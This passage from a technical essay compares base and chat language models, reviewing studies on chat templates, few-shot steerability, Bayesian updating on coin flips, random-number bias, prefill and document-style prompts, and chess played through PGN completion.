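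The main experiment in the same paper gives another reason not to treat a chat model without its template as a base model. Given openings with no topic, the GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. The Llama models' most common category, literature, made up only 9 percent of their outputs. Post-training on code and mathematics might explain the GPT-OSS result, but so might pretraining. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, which had different post-training, wrote about very similar topics (0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical). This suggests that Qwen's topics come from pretraining, unless the two versions also shared much of their later training data.

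### Accuracy with and without the template

Chat models can also be less accurate than their base models, and Yun and colleagues did test the base model for this comparison. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.2-3B and the versions they trained from it.

| | Base model | Trained with template, tested with it | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
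| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| WebQuestions (short factual answers) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |

Removing the template closed 96 percent of the gap to the base model on WebQuestions, 67 percent on WSC273, and almost none of it on MMLU. The paper describes WebQuestions and WSC273 as barely sensitive to format, which is hard to reconcile with the WebQuestions score more than doubling. On HumanEval, the chat model without its template did better than the base model. A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a program, so it already looks like a document to continue, and a template around it may interfere.

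On GSM8K and IFEval, by contrast, training had raised scores well above the base model's, and removing the template lowered them to slightly below that level. Removing the template can also weaken trained refusals. Except on MMLU, removing it undid much of what training had done, both gains and losses. These scores come from one small model with one round of SFT.

Yun and colleagues attribute the GSM8K and IFEval results to a match between the formats in training and in use. The last column supports this explanation, since a model trained without a template did at least as well on both tests with plain prompts. The explanation fits less well with the result of choosing at random among several chat templates, which gave 53 percent on IFEval, far above the 31 percent for the usual template.

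In a more recent test, the template lowered accuracy in mathematics. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, mainly study what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. To choose a prompt for that work, they gave six released chat models the same 200 mathematics questions with and without the template. In the paper, "Base" means a chat model that runs its layers in the normal order, so the comparison includes no base model in the usual sense.

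| Correct answers | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |

The first three differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the last two could easily be, since they are differences of only four questions and one question.

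Yun and colleagues' GSM8K prompt contained five solved problems, and the model could write out its working before answering. Westerhoff and colleagues, whereas, gave one trivial example (1 + 1 = 2), told the models to give only the final answer, in a box, and cut off every reply after 50 tokens. A model that began to explain its working would usually reach that limit before answering and score zero.

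The 50-token limit is a likely reason for the collapse of Qwen3-32B, because the model did poorly under it even without the template. On the hardest questions, it got 5.6 percent right with 50 tokens, and 75 percent of its replies contained no boxed answer. With 1,024 tokens, it got 37 percent right. The template would make this problem worse if it encourages the model to explain itself, as chat models normally do.

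The template doesn't have to have this effect. In a larger test on 10,000 questions, Westerhoff and colleagues kept the template but presented the trivial example as an earlier exchange, with the user asking for 1 + 1 and the assistant replying with only a boxed 2. Qwen3-32B then got 51.4 percent right, compared with 34.8 percent for the plain prompt, and nearly every reply had a box. Llama-3.2-3B got 18.8 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the plain prompt, so its large loss almost disappeared. Prefilling the reply with the start of the box worked about as well for both models. The wording of the request also changed between these prompts, so the exact effect of the earlier exchange is uncertain.

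The template's effect on mathematics therefore seems to depend on whether the model has enough tokens to work through the problem and whether the prompt shows what a reply should look like. Testing the same six models with and without the template at both 50 and 1,024 tokens would show how much of the loss comes from the token limit.

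## Giving solved examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples of a task before the new case. Westerhoff and colleagues' example, 1 + 1 = 2, taught Qwen3-32B no new mathematics, so it probably helped by showing the model what a reply should look like. Examples can also carry information that no model could have learned in training, such as what one person likes. Chat models are still good at learning a task from examples, but they are often worse than their base models at using examples to learn about a person.

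### Three places to put the examples

Suppose the task is to predict how one person rates films. As raw text, a prompt with two solved examples might look like this (the ratings are invented):

```
Description: One person's film ratings, from 1 to 5.

Input: a three-hour war epic
Output: 2

Input: a short silent comedy
Output: 5

Input: a three-hour courtroom drama
Output:
```

The model continues after the last "Output:". The blank line after each answer marks where it ends. This format is usual for base models, and it also works with a chat model if the software leaves out the chat template.

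The same text, from "Description" to the last "Output:", can also go into a single user message inside the chat template. The conversation then contains no earlier replies.

In the third format, the examples become alternating user and assistant turns. The task description comes first, usually as a system message. The next user message is just "a three-hour war epic", and the assistant's reply is just "2". The next pair is "a short silent comedy" and "5". The last user message is "a three-hour courtroom drama", and the model writes the reply. The model didn't write the earlier replies, but they appear in the conversation as if it had.

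Evaluation software often chooses between raw text and chat turns for the examples without the user noticing. According to the *entry points* page of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, the chat template is off by default, so even a chat model gets its examples as raw text. According to the program's guide to chat templates, switching the template on also formats the examples as alternating turns, unless the user disables that separately. The number of examples can vary too, because a task may have its own default. The *common pitfalls* page therefore recommends printing the prompts the model receives. A published few-shot score for a chat model is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

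### Recalling a skill or learning about a person

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two uses of examples. One is capability elicitation, which means using examples to bring out something the model already knows how to do. If a base model sees three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, it will probably translate the fourth. The three pairs teach it almost no French, but they make clear that the task is translation. Solved examples in chess prompts may help in the same way. Chat models need the translation examples less because they can follow an instruction to translate.

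In-context steerability is the ability to let examples in the prompt override prior expectations and shift the output distribution. Knowing a lot about films doesn't tell a model whether this particular person likes courtroom dramas. It has to consider many possible kinds of viewer and use the ratings to work out which are likely. If $h$ stands for a kind of viewer, the ideal prediction for a new rating $y$ is

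$$p(y \mid \text{examples}) = \sum_h p(y \mid h)\, p(h \mid \text{examples}).$$

Suppose half of all viewers dislike long films and rate them low 80 percent of the time, while the other half rate them low 20 percent of the time. Without examples, the chance of a low rating for the courtroom drama is 50 percent. The low rating for the war epic raises the chance that this person dislikes long films to 80 percent, and the chance of another low rating to 68 percent. A model that uses the example correctly should therefore raise its estimate to about 68 percent, rather than leave it at 50 percent or raise it to 99 percent.

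### How post-training affects the use of examples

Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources to test this kind of adaptation. In many of the tasks, the model predicts one person's survey answers, film ratings or choices between flights. In others, it writes another poem of a given kind, generates another draw from a random process, or makes a judgment under uncertainty.

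The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main measure was loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the real output, so lower is better. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they also measured accuracy, which is how often the model's top answer was right. Scores are averages over different numbers of examples. Prompts were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left room for up to 21 earlier answers in the World Values Survey but only two in a survey of British opinions.

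The base models all got a plain prompt with the labels "Description", "Input" and "Output". For the chat models, the researchers tried three prompts:

- The base-style prompt was the same plain text.
- The simple chat prompt gave the description and then the examples as alternating turns.
- The detailed chat prompt added an explanation that the outputs might come from a random process, that the order of the examples didn't matter, and that the reply should contain only the output.

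They then used the prompt that worked best for each chat model, which was the base-style prompt for Llama and the detailed chat prompt for Gemma and Qwen. As a check, they ran the same experiment on eight tests of general capability, including MMLU, reading comprehension and judging whether film reviews are positive.

| | Comparisons | Chat model worse | No significant difference | Chat model better |
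|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fixed answers | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss, fixed answers (Gemma and Qwen) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, fixed answers (Llama) | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss, free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, general capability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The accuracy results in the first row sum to 75, which is also the total number of loss comparisons on tasks with fixed answers, so the stated total of 76 is probably an error. The results in the last row are one short of the stated total, for no obvious reason. Neither discrepancy changes the pattern that chat models mostly kept or improved their accuracy on general capability tests but were often worse at adapting to a person or an unfamiliar source. Two of their seven gains in the first row were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

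One of the free-text tasks was to predict replies written by other chatbots. Surprisingly, all three chat models did worse on it than their base models, with Gemma's loss rising from 125 to 259. Training a model to write like an assistant evidently doesn't make it better at predicting how other assistants write.

### Why the plain format is not enough

These results are good evidence that base-style formatting alone does not restore steerability in these chat models. For Gemma and Qwen, the base-style prompt did worse overall than the detailed chat prompt, which still left them well behind their base models. The chat version of Llama did best with the base-style prompt, but it still had a higher loss than the base version given the same prompt in 11 of 25 comparisons on tasks with fixed answers. The chat models also had an advantage, because three prompts were tried on them and only one on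 the base models.

Other prompts might have worked better. The researchers chose one prompt per model for the whole collection rather than one for each task, and none of the three prompts put all the examples into one user message. Qwen's chat prompts also included an empty reasoning section, so the study does not show whether the model would predict a person's answers better after thinking about their earlier ones. The models are also fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

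Llama's smaller losses might mean plain text works better than the counts for Gemma and Qwen suggest. But Llama 3.1 is an older model and may have had lighter post-training. Separate results for all three models with all three prompts would help tell these explanations apart.

### Worse guesses or too much confidence

A higher loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned less from the examples. Suppose two models each answer 65 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. One always gives its chosen answer a probability of 65 percent, and its average loss is 0.65. The other always gives its chosen answer 99 percent, and its average loss is 1.62.

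Something similar seems to have happened in the study. The table shows scores on two tasks, first for the base model and then for the chat model. In the number game, a person sees a few numbers and decides whether another number belongs with them, and the model has to predict the decision.

| | Survey accuracy | Survey loss | Number game accuracy | Number game loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 64.3% → 65.6% | 0.71 → 1.80 |
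| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 69.8% → 71.0% | 0.70 → 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 62.5% → 67.5% | 0.86 → 0.77 |

In the number game, the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were slightly more accurate than their base models but had much higher losses. They were also less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. For Gemma, the average mismatch rose from 3 to 16 percentage points. Sorensen and colleagues measured calibration on five tasks. Both chat models were less well calibrated than their base models on all five, but Llama's chat version was better calibrated than its base model on four.

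A higher temperature can partly correct overconfidence without changing the top answer. The study's losses are based on unadjusted probabilities, so they may exaggerate how much information the chat models failed to take from the examples. But overconfidence alone can't explain the 35 significant drops in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top answer.

A low loss also doesn't prove that a model has understood someone's tastes. In the flight task, a model saw which of three flights a traveller had chosen on earlier occasions and predicted the next choice. Assigning equal probability to each flight would give a loss of about 1.10, assuming natural logarithms. The base models had higher losses, between 1.29 and 1.45, although their top choice was right 41 to 44 percent of the time. They may have given some probability to text that was not a valid answer. They seem to have learned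 a little about each traveller, but their performance is a weak standard for a chat model to match.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three possible explanations for the difference between the two kinds of task. Post-training may give a model priors too strong for examples to override, put too much weight on tasks with a single right answer, or fit the model too closely to particular benchmarks. Repeating the experiment after each stage of post-training would at least show when the drop begins.

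### What retraining restored

The same study provides a way to estimate how much improvement was still possible after prompting. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on sequences that each contain a description and a shuffled set of examples from one source. The model learns to predict each output in turn. For the first output, it usually has only the description (and any input), so it must spread its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier examples.

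The main version started from base models and used about 39,000 sequences. On test tasks from new sources, it usually matched the base models. On tasks with fixed answers, its accuracy was about the same in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two, while its loss was lower in 14 and tied in one. On free text, its loss was the same in 28 of 33 comparisons, lower in four and higher in one.

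In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to recovery, the researchers applied the same training to the chat models. The table gives averages over the three model families, with the first three rows scaled so that the main version scores 1.00.

| | Base model | Chat model | Retrained base model | Retrained chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, fixed answers | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy, fixed answers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
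| Loss, free text | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Distance from target distribution, no examples | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Distinct valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

Retraining the chat models closed 83 percent of their gap to the base models in free-text loss and brought their loss on tasks with fixed answers below the base models'. So post-training had not permanently removed these chat models' ability to adapt to examples. A better prompt might not have achieved the same result, because the retraining may have taught the skill again. The average difference in accuracy was tiny before retraining, which suggests that much of the improvement on tasks with fixed answers came from better-calibrated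 probabilities.

The last three rows come from 22 tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a chemical element or inventing an email address. Each model wrote 100 answers per task, and the score is the number of different valid answers. Three examples without a description raised the chat models' score from 11.7 to 21.5, which is 30 percent of the way to the base models' best score of 44.2. Adding the description did not raise the score further. Examples helped the base models much more, because fewer than 20 percent of their answers were valid without them. The gap between base and chat models is therefore visible only when the prompt includes examples.

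The row on target distributions covers seven sets of questions, including opinion surveys and draws from an urn of coloured balls. Sorensen and colleagues write that chat models were further from the target than base models on every task, but in their table Llama's chat version came closer to the target than its base model on the urn. These prompts contained no examples, so the results show how a description affects a model rather than how well the model learns from examples.

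The researchers also asked people to judge Gemma's answers to open-ended chat prompts. On both sets of prompts, the retrained base model gave more distinct valid answers than the chat model. It beat the prompted base model on only one set, and its answers often failed to meet specific requirements such as a word limit.

Retraining a base model in this way does not produce a good assistant. The retrained Gemma scored about 6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 54 for the ordinary chat version, and 41 percent on IFEval, compared with 81 percent.

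### Coin flips and film ratings

Examples can move a chat model towards the right probabilities on a simpler task. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence listing the results of earlier coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. They used total variation distance (TV), which is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. With only two outcomes, TV is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of heads.

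Without examples, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model that the coin was biased made little difference, and the model usually still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent. Chat models used this information somewhat better, especially for coins that always landed on the same side. Examples worked better than descriptions for both kinds of model. For Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, three example flips reduced TV considerably, but even 100 did not produce a full match.

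Gupta and colleagues compared the models with Bayes' rule. If someone's initial belief about a coin is worth $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails, then after $k$ heads in $n$ flips the chance of another head is

$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

For example, a starting belief equivalent to having seen seven heads and three tails puts the chance of heads at 70 percent. After 100 flips with 20 heads, that estimate falls to about 25 percent, so even a poor starting belief matters little once there is enough evidence. The researchers conclude that most of the models' remaining error comes from poor starting beliefs, not from how the models update them.

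Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They changed the coin's bias from 75 to 25 percent heads halfway through 100 flips, and fitted a version of the rule that gradually discounts older flips by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by $\gamma$ at each new flip. At $\gamma = 1$, older flips keep their full weight. Over a long sequence, the latest flip accounts for a share $1 - \gamma$ of the prediction.

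| | Base model: $\gamma$ | Chat model: $\gamma$ | Weight of latest flip, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% → 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% → 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% → 9% |

By this fit, Llama's chat version bases more than half of its prediction on the latest flip. That is too much for estimating a steady bias, however many examples the prompt contains. The first explanation Sorensen and colleagues suggest is that chat models cling to strong prior expectations, but Llama's chat version does the opposite here. The explanation could still hold for surveys, since a chat model may have firmer expectations about people's opinions than about a coin. Mistral changed in the other direction, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

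The coin experiment doesn't quite show recovery, since the chat models were no worse than their base models at using a stated bias to begin with. It also measures probabilities directly rather than chat models' random draws, which examples have been less successful at fixing.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later found larger errors in seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked it to predict the next flip after different numbers of flips. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while those of larger models tended to go too far towards 0 or 100. The smaller models' predictions could also differ clearly when the same flips appeared in a single prompt instead of one per turn. Samanta and colleagues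 conclude that the earlier study's close match with Bayes' rule depends heavily on circumstances.

They also tested something close to the film-rating example. Each model received descriptions of four types of viewer, based on real ratings, and then 50 ratings from one person. It had to identify the person's type and predict their rating of another film. The researchers replaced film titles with anonymous labels so that the models couldn't use prior knowledge of the films. Larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, with TV from the ideal answer falling from 0.61 for the smallest Llama to 0.45 for the largest. But their predicted ratings were further from the ideal distribution, with TV rising from 0.28 to 0.53. The TV for predicted ratings was 0.66 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

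The models could not have matched the ideal predictions exactly, because they saw only each type's average ratings, while the ideal calculation used the full distributions. All seven models had this limitation, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones made worse predictions. Adding the model's own inference of the viewer's most likely type to the prompt reduced the error for some models, but the gains were modest and uneven. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused any of these errors.

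## Presenting the task as a document to continue

Customers of closed models usually can't remove the chat template, but they can make the text inside it look less like a conversation. The hope is that a chat model given part of a story or a letter will continue it roughly as its base model would.

### Three ways to write the prompt

Suppose someone wants a short story that doesn't sound like an assistant wrote it. The most direct method is to prefill the reply, which means writing its first words and having the model continue. The user's message asks for a story, and the assistant's turn already contains "The ferry had stopped running in October, but". The model can't open with "Sure, here's a story" and will most likely finish the sentence. Probably few of the replies used in post-training start this way, so pretraining may have more influence on what follows. However, the prompt still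 contains role markers, which signal a conversation.

A document prompt gives more context, as in this invented example:

```
THE LAST FERRY
by Ida Marsh
Harbour Review, Spring 1987

The ferry had stopped running in October, but
```

The start of the document can go in the user's message with a request to continue it or, where the provider allows prefill, at the start of the reply. A base model has seen many pages with a title, an author and a date at the top, and these details help it predict the text below. For example, a story in a small magazine from 1987 is unlikely to read like an assistant's answer. The move list of a chess game is also a document the model can continue.

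A file-printing prompt has the model play a program. The system message might tell it to act as a Unix terminal and reply only with what the terminal would display. The user then sends only the command `cat last_ferry.txt`, which prints the file's contents. Because a terminal doesn't greet anyone or offer further help, the model has to drop the assistant's manner to follow the instruction closely. The file can contain anything, including a bad first draft of a story, and the user doesn't have to write any of it.

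The opening words matter in all of these prompts. Fortier and colleagues found that opening with "Sure! Happy to help." made even base models converge on a few metaphors, so a prefill should probably use the document's own words rather than a polite introduction.

### How these prompts fail

Commentary is the easiest failure to spot. The model may write "Here is the continuation" before the story, or offer afterwards to make it darker. Given a prompt that looks like a command to print a file, it may explain what the command does. A simple filter catches much of this commentary. The model may also imitate a real terminal too closely and print an error saying that the file doesn't exist.

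A tidy ending is harder to filter out. The opening above could belong to a long story, but a chat model may finish it in 400 words with a reconciliation at the harbour. Comparing only the first 200 words of each continuation reduces the effect of early endings on other measurements. Each model's rate of early endings is then worth reporting separately.

The assistant's style can also persist when the text follows a document heading. A complaint from a furious tenant may be calm, fair to the landlord and neatly divided into paragraphs, yet contain no stock phrase that a filter could catch. Detecting this requires comparing the letter with the base model's continuations of the same document. Whether the letter would pass for human writing is a separate question.

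### Who still offers prefill or plain completion

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had closed off much of this access. Anthropic's *Create a Message* explains that if the last message in a request has the assistant role, the model continues directly from it, a technique known as prefill. Its example is a multiple-choice question with the reply begun as "The best answer is (". Newer models return an error instead. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 reject prefill, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept it. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects temperature settings.

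For continuations, the guide recommends quoting the unfinished text in a user message, describing it as an interrupted response and asking the model to continue. This gives less control than prefill, because the model starts a new reply and can begin it in any way. Describing the text as the model's own response may also be the wrong hint for a story or a letter, since it implies that an assistant wrote the opening.

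OpenAI's Completions API used to accept plain text without a conversation. When OpenAI made GPT-4 generally available to developers, it labelled the Completions API "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later listed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for shutdown on September 28, 2026. By November, it no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they had closed on schedule. The list doesn't mention the Completions API itself. Without davinci-002, researchers can't use OpenAI's API to repeat the study of writing style that used it as a substitute for a base model.

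Some other providers offer prefill under the name "prefix". The July 2026 version of Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* shows how to keep a pirate-themed assistant speaking French by starting its reply with a French phrase. Huawei Cloud documented prefix completion in August 2026 and suggests it for articles, stories and poems. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* described a similar feature in May 2025, but that description may no longer apply.

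With open weights, none of this depends on a provider, because the user can add the opening words after the assistant marker and leave out the end-of-turn marker.

### Random numbers with a prefilled answer

Prefill can help when a chat model formats its reply badly, as in Westerhoff and colleagues' mathematics test. Random numbers pose a different problem, because a model can format every reply correctly and still answer 17 each time.

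In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 base models with their chat versions by asking each for a random whole number. The chat models received the request inside their templates, with the reply prefilled as "Answer: ". The base models received a completion prompt with two solved examples, ending in "A:". Both prompts therefore stopped where a number should come next. For the Qwen3 models, which normally write out their reasoning first, Ansari closed the reasoning section in advance.

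Instead of drawing samples, Ansari calculated the probability of every possible answer. For each number $n$, this is

$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v),$$

where $v$ covers two spellings of the number, with and without a space in front. The stopping probability is necessary because a model that writes "1" may be about to write "17". Dividing each $P(n)$ by their total gives the distribution among valid answers.

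The calculation avoids a serious problem with small samples. With 100 draws from 1 to 30, even a perfectly uniform generator would appear, on average, to have a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.22 from uniform. Several base models have a true TV much lower than that. The table gives their TV for numbers from 1 to 30, where the maximum is 0.967.

| | Base model | Prefilled chat model | Most likely number, base → chat |
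|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 → 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 → 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 → 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 → 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 → 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 → 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 → 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 → 17 |
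| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 → 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 → 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 → 17 |

Every prefilled chat model's distribution was further from uniform than its base model's. The most likely number also changed in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the chat models had not simply sharpened their base models' distributions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, 0.178. The chat version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 only 0.0004, so raising the temperature would not make 17 the most likely number again.

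This fits poorly with Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that SFT mostly brings out preferences the base model already has, at least if it extends beyond metaphors. However, the two solved examples in the base prompt may explain some of the differences.

Ansari's results for the five most concentrated chat models also show the effect of the prefill itself. The next table lists each chat model's TV, its most likely number, and that number's probability.

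| | Base model | Chat model, no prefill | Chat model, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.963 (17, 99.7%) | 0.966 (17, 100.0%) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.958 (15, 99.1%) | 0.964 (15, 99.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.926 (17, 91.9%) | 0.946 (17, 98.0%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.921 (12, 80.7%) | 0.960 (15, 99.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.943 (17, 97.6%) | 0.924 (17, 95.7%) |

The prefill moved four of the five models further from uniform and closed only 4 percent of the gap for the fifth, Qwen3-8B. It also changed Qwen3-1.7B's most common answer from 12 to 15, so a single added word can change which number a model produces most often, though the degree of concentration was much more stable.

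These five models already replied with a bare number nearly every time, so the prefill had almost no formatting errors to fix. Ansari left Gemma 2 2B out of the main comparison. Its chat version gave a bare number only 0.2 percent of the time without the prefill and 2.6 percent with it, but the prefill didn't make those valid answers much more random. Among them, 17 had a probability of about 36 percent in both cases, and TV fell only from 0.573 to 0.542, compared with 0.106 for the base model.

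Prefill doesn't always fix the format either. With "Answer: " prefilled, the chat version of Mistral 7B usually started with a digit but almost never stopped after the number.

Ansari suggests two remedies for users who need random numbers: rescaling the model's probabilities so that only valid answers count, or using an outside random number generator. Rescaling has the same limitation as prefill. The distances in these tables are already calculated over valid answers only, so Gemma 3 4B would still choose 17 almost every time. An outside generator would work, but it wouldn't recover the model's own skill.

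The study covers models with up to 8 billion parameters and mainly one wording of the request. The chat models never received the base models' completion prompt. "Answer: " gives a model little of a document to continue, and a chat model might behave differently if it were partway through a list of random numbers.

### Stories with the same opening

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap in its design. The study tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The base models continued from those words, while the chat models were told to write a story beginning with them. A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, such as genre, location and main character. The diversity score is the average entropy of these labels.

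Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger chat models mostly wrote less varied ones. The gap between base and chat models therefore grew with size, so prompting may not recover more in large models than results from small ones suggest. Having the chat models brainstorm first or write several stories in one reply did not close the gap. Springer and colleagues conclude that better prompting would not eliminate the loss of variety. They tested too few prompting methods to support that conclusion, especially as they did not try starting the chat models' replies with the same four words.

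In another experiment in the paper that is relevant to document headings, the researchers pretrained small models on passages preceded by tags for attributes such as topic, location and the people involved. During SFT, they almost entirely prevented the models from learning which tags to choose, so those choices still came from pretraining. The finished models wrote their own tags before each story. The 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.30 for diversity, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.56 for an ordinary base model. When it skipped the tags, its score fell to 7.01.

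Much of the variety evidently came from the model's choice of tags. In a document prompt, a person usually chooses the title and author, so changing the title for each story would add variety that didn't come from the model. A fair test would use the same heading for every sample. Asking an ordinary chat model to invent its own headings may help less than the tags did in this experiment. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with tags only during SFT scored 7.06, not far above the 6.64 from ordinary SFT, while one that had also seen tags in pretraining scored 7.67.

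Neither study gives a chat model a titled document or a file to print. The nearest example is janus's Python session, an anecdote about one old model, and that prompt worked much less well inside a chat-style dialogue. A file-printing prompt sent through a chat template is also inside a chat-style dialogue, so it may have the same weakness.

A direct test would give a base model and its chat version the same document opening, as a completion prompt for the base model and as a prefill for the chat model. In separate conditions, the chat model would get an ordinary request, to show how much the document helped, and a file-printing prompt. *Mind the Gap* ran part of this test without the chat template, and a gap remained between base and chat models. With the template, a document prompt would also have to counteract the effect of the role markers.

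## Chess as a case of recovery by prompt

A chess game's move list is a convenient document for testing recovery, because a chess program can check whether the model's next move is legal and how good it is. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues plain text without a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. On the Elo scale, a player rated $R$ facing an opponent rated $R_o$ can expect an average score of

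$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An 1800 player should therefore score about 64 percent against a 1700 player and 24 percent against a 2000 player. This fits Slatton's results against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The model readily beat level 4, which he rated at 1700, and lost to level 5, which he rated at 2000. It never tried an illegal move.

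Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play decent chess, even with board descriptions and written-out reasoning. It lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He concluded that RLHF had made the chat models bad at chess and that the "pure completion model" had kept the skill.

### Why a game record suits a text predictor

Chess players store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), which lists facts about the game and then its moves. A prompt in this format might look like this (the players are invented):

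```
[White "A. Moreno"]
[Black "L. Halvorsen"]
[WhiteElo "2410"]
[BlackElo "2385"]
[Result "0-1"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

"Nf3" means that White moved a knight to f3, so Black's second move comes next in the document. The result "0-1" means that Black won. A good prediction is therefore a move that a strong player would make in a game they went on to win.

In one chat version of this prompt, a system message tells the model to act as a chess tutor and reply with a single move. The user's message contains "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the model starts a new reply. Another chat version puts each move in its own message, with "e4" from the user, "e5" from the assistant and "Nf3" from the user. All three versions contain the same moves, but only the PGN prompt looks like the files people use to publish games.

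OpenAI's models probably saw many such files. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes an OpenAI paper according to which the PGN games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. Predicting the next move in games like these usually means predicting a reasonable one.

Predicting the move a person would play doesn't always mean trying to win. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a game in which White brought out the king on move two, a terrible opening called the Bongcloud that people play as a joke. The model brought out its own king in reply, which is also a terrible move but is how people often respond to the joke.

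Carlini also tested the model on puzzles taken from real games, giving it all the moves that led to each position. When he replaced those moves with a legal but absurd sequence that reached the same position, the model did only about half as well. The strange moves may have suggested that the players were weak, or they may have made the pieces harder for the model to track. Either way, a fair test needs a plausible game as well as the right notation.

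### Getting gpt-3.5-turbo to play legally

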